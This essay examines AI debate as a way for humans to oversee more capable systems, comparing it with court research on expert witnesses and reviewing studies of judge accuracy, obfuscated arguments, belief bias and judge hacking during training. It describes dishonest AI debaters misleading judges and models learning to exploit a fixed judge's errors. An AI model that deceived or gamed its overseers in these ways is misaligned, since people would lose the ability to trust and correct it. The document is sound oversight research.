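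About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from a misleading answer to a check. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the checking model answered "no", which made an essentially honest claim look false. About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes happened when it confirmed that something the dishonest debater had said was true and took this as support for the debater's answer, even though it was irrelevant.

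The larger judge was right 98% of the time without any checks, so checks could lower its accuracy far more than raise it. Harder debates might give a different result. The first kind of mistake also comes partly from the checking model, and a developer could reduce it by asking that model for the relevant passage instead of a one-word answer. The second kind seems more likely to affect people, because a debate judge who confirms one impressive figure may well trust everything else the debater says.

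A developer could guard against this by asking both debaters to predict the result before the judge runs a check. The test is worth running if Alice expects the small copy to pass and Bob expects it to fail, but if both expect a "yes", the answer can't help the judge choose between them. The debaters should also get to respond to the result. In the human debates on stories, 8% of the wrong verdicts came from judges who changed their minds and stopped at once, before anyone could answer their new reasoning. Courts avoid some of this by barring jurors from private research, which neither side would have a chance to correct.

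Banning checks would also avoid these mistakes, but it would leave the debate judge with no evidence beyond what Alice and Bob say about the retraining plan. It seems better to allow checks and have the debaters argue about what each one shows. They would still have to argue about whether the company can learn enough about the full-sized system from a small copy that passes every test, and the only direct way to find out may be to carry out the plan.

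## Human expert witnesses and debaters more capable than any human

If no test can settle whether a retraining plan is safe, the debate judge has to decide based on what the debaters say. Courts have the same problem when two experts contradict each other. But a human expert knows only what a human can learn, and other people in the field can catch the expert's mistakes. AI debaters may eventually know more than anyone who could check them.

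### The lay fact-finder's puzzle

*Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes Learned Hand, who asked in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1901 how jurors could choose between two statements that each rest on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". He pointed out that courts need experts because jurors are not competent to make that choice.

Saks (2023) calls the problem the "expert dilemma". The oath and cross-examination reduce the risk of misleading testimony, but jurors who do not know the field still cannot tell how much of what they hear is accurate. Saks thinks that falling back on the expert who seems more credible only appears to solve the problem.

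In *The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?* (1993), Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller considered whether courts should have fact-finders defer to experts or be educated by them. A fact-finder who defers accepts a conclusion because an expert reached it. Allen and Miller favoured education, in which the expert explains enough for the fact-finder to reach the conclusion independently.

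In AI debate, the debaters are supposed to reduce their dispute to a point that the judge can understand, without teaching the judge the whole subject. Kenton and colleagues wrote a similar preference into the instructions for their judging model in a version without a critic. A solution could use standard undergraduate mathematics freely, but the model had to mark it wrong if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, partly because the solver might cite theorems that do not exist.

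The case for deferring to experts is stronger in court than in AI debate. Instead of asking jurors whether a drug causes a disease, a court could ask them whether most scientists in the field think it does, and most of those scientists have no stake in the trial. If only the AI debaters can answer a question, the judge has no such community to consult.

Curry and Miller, who also studied the antitrust votes, found in *Experts Judging Experts* that judges who know a subject defer less to the government agencies whose decisions they review. This may be a sign of independence, but it does not show that the expert judges were right more often. Their lower deference also depends on knowing about as much as the agency, and no human judge could match the knowledge of an AI debater that surpasses every human expert.

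### Goldman's five cues

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a lay person's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagreed. He listed five kinds of evidence that might give a novice a good reason to trust one expert over another. Most of them are much less useful when the experts are two copies of one AI model:

| Evidence | Two human experts | Two copies of one model |
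| --- | --- | --- |
| Their arguments | One may answer objections better | One may answer objections better |
| Agreement from other experts | Useful if the others are partly independent | Further copies add little |
| Credentials and ratings | May differ | The same |
| Interests and biases | May differ | The same, if both earn the same reward for winning |
| Track record | May differ | The same |

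Credentials and track records can still tell a debate judge how much the model knows. They cannot show which copy is right this time.

A human expert's interests can help a great deal in judging how far to trust their testimony. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A juror can reasonably give less weight to a paid witness when the opposing witness has nothing to gain, although in American trials both sides usually pay their experts. When two copies of one AI model debate, both have the same incentive to win, so a judge can't use incentives to decide which one to trust. Goldman was more worried about a bias that affects a whole field, because outsiders have trouble detecting it and agreement within the field then proves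 little. Two copies of one model could share a bias in the same way.

Goldman also worked out when agreement counts as evidence. Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. An expert would endorse it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The expert's endorsement doubles the odds, which raises the probability to 67%. An independent second expert with the same reliability would double the odds again and raise the probability to 80%. In general, the second expert multiplies the odds by

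P(second agrees | first agrees, claim true) / P(second agrees | first agrees, claim false)

If the second expert always copies the first, both probabilities are 1 and the novice should stay at 67%. The novice should also stay at 67% if the second expert copies the first only some of the time, as long as the copying is no more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Goldman describes a guru's blind followers as intellectual clones. Copies of an AI are closer to literal clones, so if both debaters are copies of the same AI and freely choose the same answer, the judge has little more evidence than one of them would provide.

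### What the arguments can show

To explain how arguments help, Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth only an expert can assess, from exoteric ones, which a novice can assess too. Much of what an expert says to support a conclusion is esoteric. But a novice may notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes, while the other rebuts nothing. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first expert knows more and is therefore probably right.

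That inference does not work for two copies of one model, because neither knows more than the other. But if one of two equally able debaters consistently has better answers, it may have the easier position to defend. The central claim of AI debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make the true position the easier one. Dialectical success is therefore useful evidence about AI debaters only if that claim holds for the judge in question.

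Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can produce them without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for it, as they do in adversarial legal systems. Training AI debaters on verdicts creates similar pressure, because it rewards a convincing manner whenever that manner wins.

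Goldman considered track records possibly the best evidence, and explained how a novice can check them. Only an expert can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. A developer could similarly collect questions whose answers become easy to check later, and measure how often the true answer won the debate. That would be more useful than the model's own record, which both copies share and which therefore favours neither.

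*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* criticizes Goldman's approach and argues for giving up the problem. It agrees with Goldman that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute themselves, because they lack the experts' training. AI debate depends on finding a way around this disadvantage, because the judge has to assess some part of the dispute correctly, though not settle all of it.

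### An argument for transfer

Someone who wanted to apply court research to superhuman debaters might argue as follows:

1. Lay fact-finders cope with experts who know far more than they do.
2. How well they cope does not depend on the size of the capability gap.
3. Debate judges will therefore cope with debaters more capable than any human.

Court research gives only weak support to the claim that lay fact-finders can cope with expert evidence, because most studies of real trials cannot check the verdict against the truth. Even a very good study of juries would not test whether people can cope with debaters more capable than any human. A pathologist may know vastly more medicine than a juror, but like every expert jurors have assessed, the pathologist learned at a human pace and had to understand the subject with a human memory.

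*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by contrast, assumes that no fundamental barrier would stop AI systems at human ability, and that supervision becomes harder as they move further beyond it, especially when they work at machine speed and scale. These are background assumptions, and the paper does not claim to have measured them. Because of them, Google DeepMind plans to use AI systems to help with supervision instead of relying purely on people.

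### Checking one step

The best reason to think that the gap might not matter comes from an example by Irving and colleagues. Alice and Bob are debating a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The judge has never studied this kind of mathematics, so the two keep narrowing the dispute until it concerns four statements:

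1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of some forgetful functor.
2. There is only one forgetful functor.
3. No functor has more than one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts the first three statements but says that the fourth is false. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that she must be wrong, because if there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one left adjoint, then there is only one free functor. Alice cannot attack another statement instead, because she committed at the start to where the first mistake was.

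The last step is no harder for the judge to check when the debaters are more capable, just as a Go game between champions is no harder to score than one between beginners. If each round halves the disputed part of a proof, narrowing a million steps to one takes about 20 rounds, and narrowing a billion takes about 30. Debaters who can handle a proof a thousand times longer therefore need only about ten more rounds.

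The example also depends on the debaters being evenly matched. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to lie in ways he cannot refute. Using the same model for both sides avoids this. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the numbers inside a neural network as it works. They think this access, which has no equivalent in cross-examination, would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

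Two copies of a model can also swap sides. A court cannot ask the claimant's toxicologist to argue the defence case to another jury, but a developer can have each copy defend each answer. If the same answer keeps winning, luck and speaking order are unlikely explanations. Swapping does not guarantee that both answers are argued equally well, however. Carro and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they already believe. That would give an advantage to the answer the model believes, whether or not that answer is correct.

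Irving and colleagues expected their example to make readers uneasy, because people may be bad at checking the logic of sentences whose words they do not understand, and a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical. Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as one. The judge may also lose track of a long debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive ones at a time. In theory that can be enough to judge the debate, but real people may make more mistakes when they cannot see how the parts fit together.

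Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because people can follow its rules mechanically. Irving and colleagues point out that much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody knows how to formalise. Some good arguments may even depend on methods of reasoning that humans have not yet discovered. To use such a method, a debater would first have to convince the judge that it is sound, which might be impossible. A judge who had never learned about probability would have a similar problem with a statistical argument. In the debate about retraining, Bob might not be able to reduce his best reason for expecting hidden mistakes to four short statements.

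### Flaws that neither debater can find

Narrowing a dispute to one step works only if a debater can find the bad step. An obfuscated argument is a long argument known to contain a flaw that neither debater can locate. Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. Bob has independent evidence that the conclusion is false, but every step looks right to him, so if he has to name the bad one, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly. The judge sees Bob insist that the argument is wrong without being able to say where.

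Using two copies of the same model doesn't solve this, because building such an argument can be much easier than finding its flaw. Making both copies more capable may not help either, since they can then build more complicated arguments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, proposes a protocol that gives Bob a different task:

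1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim until the judge can check it.

Bob can now respond without finding the flaw. In a simplified version of the example, he can say that each of the 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right. If mistakes in different steps are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so Alice has not established her conclusion. To do better, she has to show that one of Bob's figures is wrong, but she does not know where the flaw is either.

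The protocol guarantees that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than the opponent, but only if the argument is stable, which means roughly that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the final answer much. The 1,000-step argument is not stable. If Bob says 99.99% for each step instead of 99.9%, the combined probability rises from 37% to 90%, and it would be very hard to show which figure is right. An argument with several independent lines of support is more likely to be stable, because it can survive a mistake in one of them. The theorem alone does not establish how many of the questions that matter to developers have stable arguments.

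Court research is not much help with obfuscated arguments. A human expert who disputes another's report can usually say what is wrong with it. Studies of how jurors respond to such disagreements do not show how jurors would respond if neither expert could find the mistake.

### Experiments on the gap

Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a game between players of unequal ability. The overseer's chance of success fell as the gap in ability grew. The players were AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human judges, but they count against assuming the gap makes no difference.

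Carro and colleagues found a less regular pattern. They always used copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters but tried many judges, some of which are shown in the table. The *p* value is the probability of a change at least as large as the one observed if debate made no real difference.

| Debate judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | *p* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
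| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Debate seriously misled Gemma, a small model that was presumably far less capable than the debaters. But people improved, even though Carro and colleagues think the capability gap between judge and debaters was probably largest for human judges. The researchers suggest that debate may work best when this gap is moderate. They call this tentative because they did not vary the gap deliberately and people differ from language models in many other ways. The models may also have had less to gain because they had probably seen many of the relevant facts in training.

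The 16-point improvement for people is encouraging but less certain than it sounds. The study's 507 human participants were spread across five experiments, and the percentages imply that about 92 of them judged the main debates. With a group that size, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after debate runs from about 47% to 67%, so these people may still have been no better than a coin toss.

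Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. The final accuracy of the roughly 80 people in the consultancy group was nine points below that of the debate group, a difference that chance could easily explain with two small groups. The changes within each group favour debate more strongly, but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something more general than the answer to one question. For example, after reading a debate about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. People were right 58.4% of the time on these related questions, compared with 50.6% on the questions they answered before the debate. The 58.4% was close to the final accuracy in the main experiment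 but not significantly better than chance.

The debaters in these experiments were also not more capable than any human. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 knew more about it than most participants, but a biologist in the field could have corrected its mistakes. The gap was like the one between a jury and an expert witness. The results make it more plausible that lay people can cope with AI debaters across that kind of gap, but they are not evidence about a larger one. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

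A gap in persuasiveness could cause trouble even where the gap in knowledge is small. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money to charity differs from judging which of two answers is true, and in a debate an equally persuasive opponent might cancel the advantage. But court research cannot show how fact-finders respond to such advocates, because all the lawyers and witnesses in it were human.

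### Beliefs held before the debate

Irving and colleagues worried about a debate in which one debater, Alice, opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The other debater, Bob, has only one line of argument to change the judge's mind, and it may rest on something that both debaters accept but the judge does not. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they agree with its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias.

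In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 from sceptics. Debate helped both groups, but it helped the mainstream group more. This is a mixed result for supervision, because a developer needs debate most when the judge starts out wrong, as the sceptics did.

Carro and colleagues found a more severe version of the problem when they instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about each topic. Debate raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 91% to 93% when the assigned belief was true, but lowered it from 13% to 8% when the belief was false. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers told the models to play a part, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. The models' reluctance to do so may therefore reflect how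 they interpreted the prompt more than how people revise their beliefs.

Irving and colleagues list several possible remedies for belief bias. Developers could select judges who are less prone to it, since cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted belief bias in one psychological study. Another study found less of it in people who were better at thinking of alternative premises. Instructions may also help, because people score higher on science tests when the questions ask what they know instead of what they believe. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. None of these studies involved AI debate, but a developer could test the remedies with little effort on questions with known answers.

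### Training against a fixed judge

A judge's bias may do little harm if debaters run into it only occasionally. Training can make it matter far more. Suppose a system is defending wrong answers and has two styles of argument, one that wins 10% of the time and one that wins 40% of the time. At first it uses the more successful style in only 5% of debates. Each round of training then changes how often it uses each style in proportion to how often that style wins:

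| Rounds of training | Use of the more successful style | Wrong answers that win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 15% |
| 2 | 46% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 33% |
| 4 | 93% | 38% |

The same person judges throughout training, but wrong answers win about three times as often by the end. Running more debates with this judge would not average out the mistakes, because training has made almost all of them the same kind of error.

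The example leaves out the opponent, which is also being trained. If the opponent finds a reply that brings the 40% down to 10%, the advantage disappears. The damage lasts only when the opponent can't find a reply that changes the judge's mind. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous, and they rely on the opponent to make it safe. They considered rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, but thought this might lead them to agree on lies that sound consistent.

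Voudouris and colleagues (2026), whose work Carro and colleagues discuss, show that systematic errors by the judge could allow dishonest debaters to win, a risk that a varied panel of judges might reduce. They argue that what matters is how the judge does on the worst claims a debater could steer the debate toward, not the judge's average accuracy. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving included understanding the limits of human judgement in a research agenda.

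Most court research measures something closer to average accuracy. Lawyers do select experts for their effect on juries, and Goldman notes that a witness regularly hired by defence lawyers has a financial interest in testifying strongly. But a witness faces different jurors in each trial, while AI debaters in training may face the same judge, or a model of that judge, every time.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this kind of adaptation in small AI models. The models were trained to solve school mathematics problems, with rewards from a fixed judging model and no opposing debater. In one pairing of solver and judge, the judge accepted 57% of answers before training and 91% after, while the share of right answers fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 pairings improved average accuracy by more than 4 percentage points at any stage. When Wang instead rewarded the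 larger of the two solvers for right answers, its accuracy rose by about 5 points, so it could have learned more.

Wang also asked whether the damage depended on the capability gap or on the judge's own ability. Kenton and colleagues had written that the problem "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (the system in training). Across 12 pairings, Wang found that the eventual error was lower when the judging model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a correlation of −0.69). Wang found no clear relationship with the gap, but 12 pairings were too few to separate the two explanations.

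If a judge's own accuracy turned out to matter more than the capability gap between judge and debater, better judges would remain worthwhile even as debaters became more capable. But only one of Wang's judging models was smaller than the system it judged, whereas superhuman debaters would be more capable than their human judges.

Google DeepMind's plan assumes that AI progress will have no large sudden jumps, so that developers can test a method at one level of capability before relying on it at the next. For debate, this would mean retraining the debaters at each level and checking whether the judge stays accurate as training continues. These tests need questions with known answers, which will be harder to find once the debaters know more than the people writing the questions.
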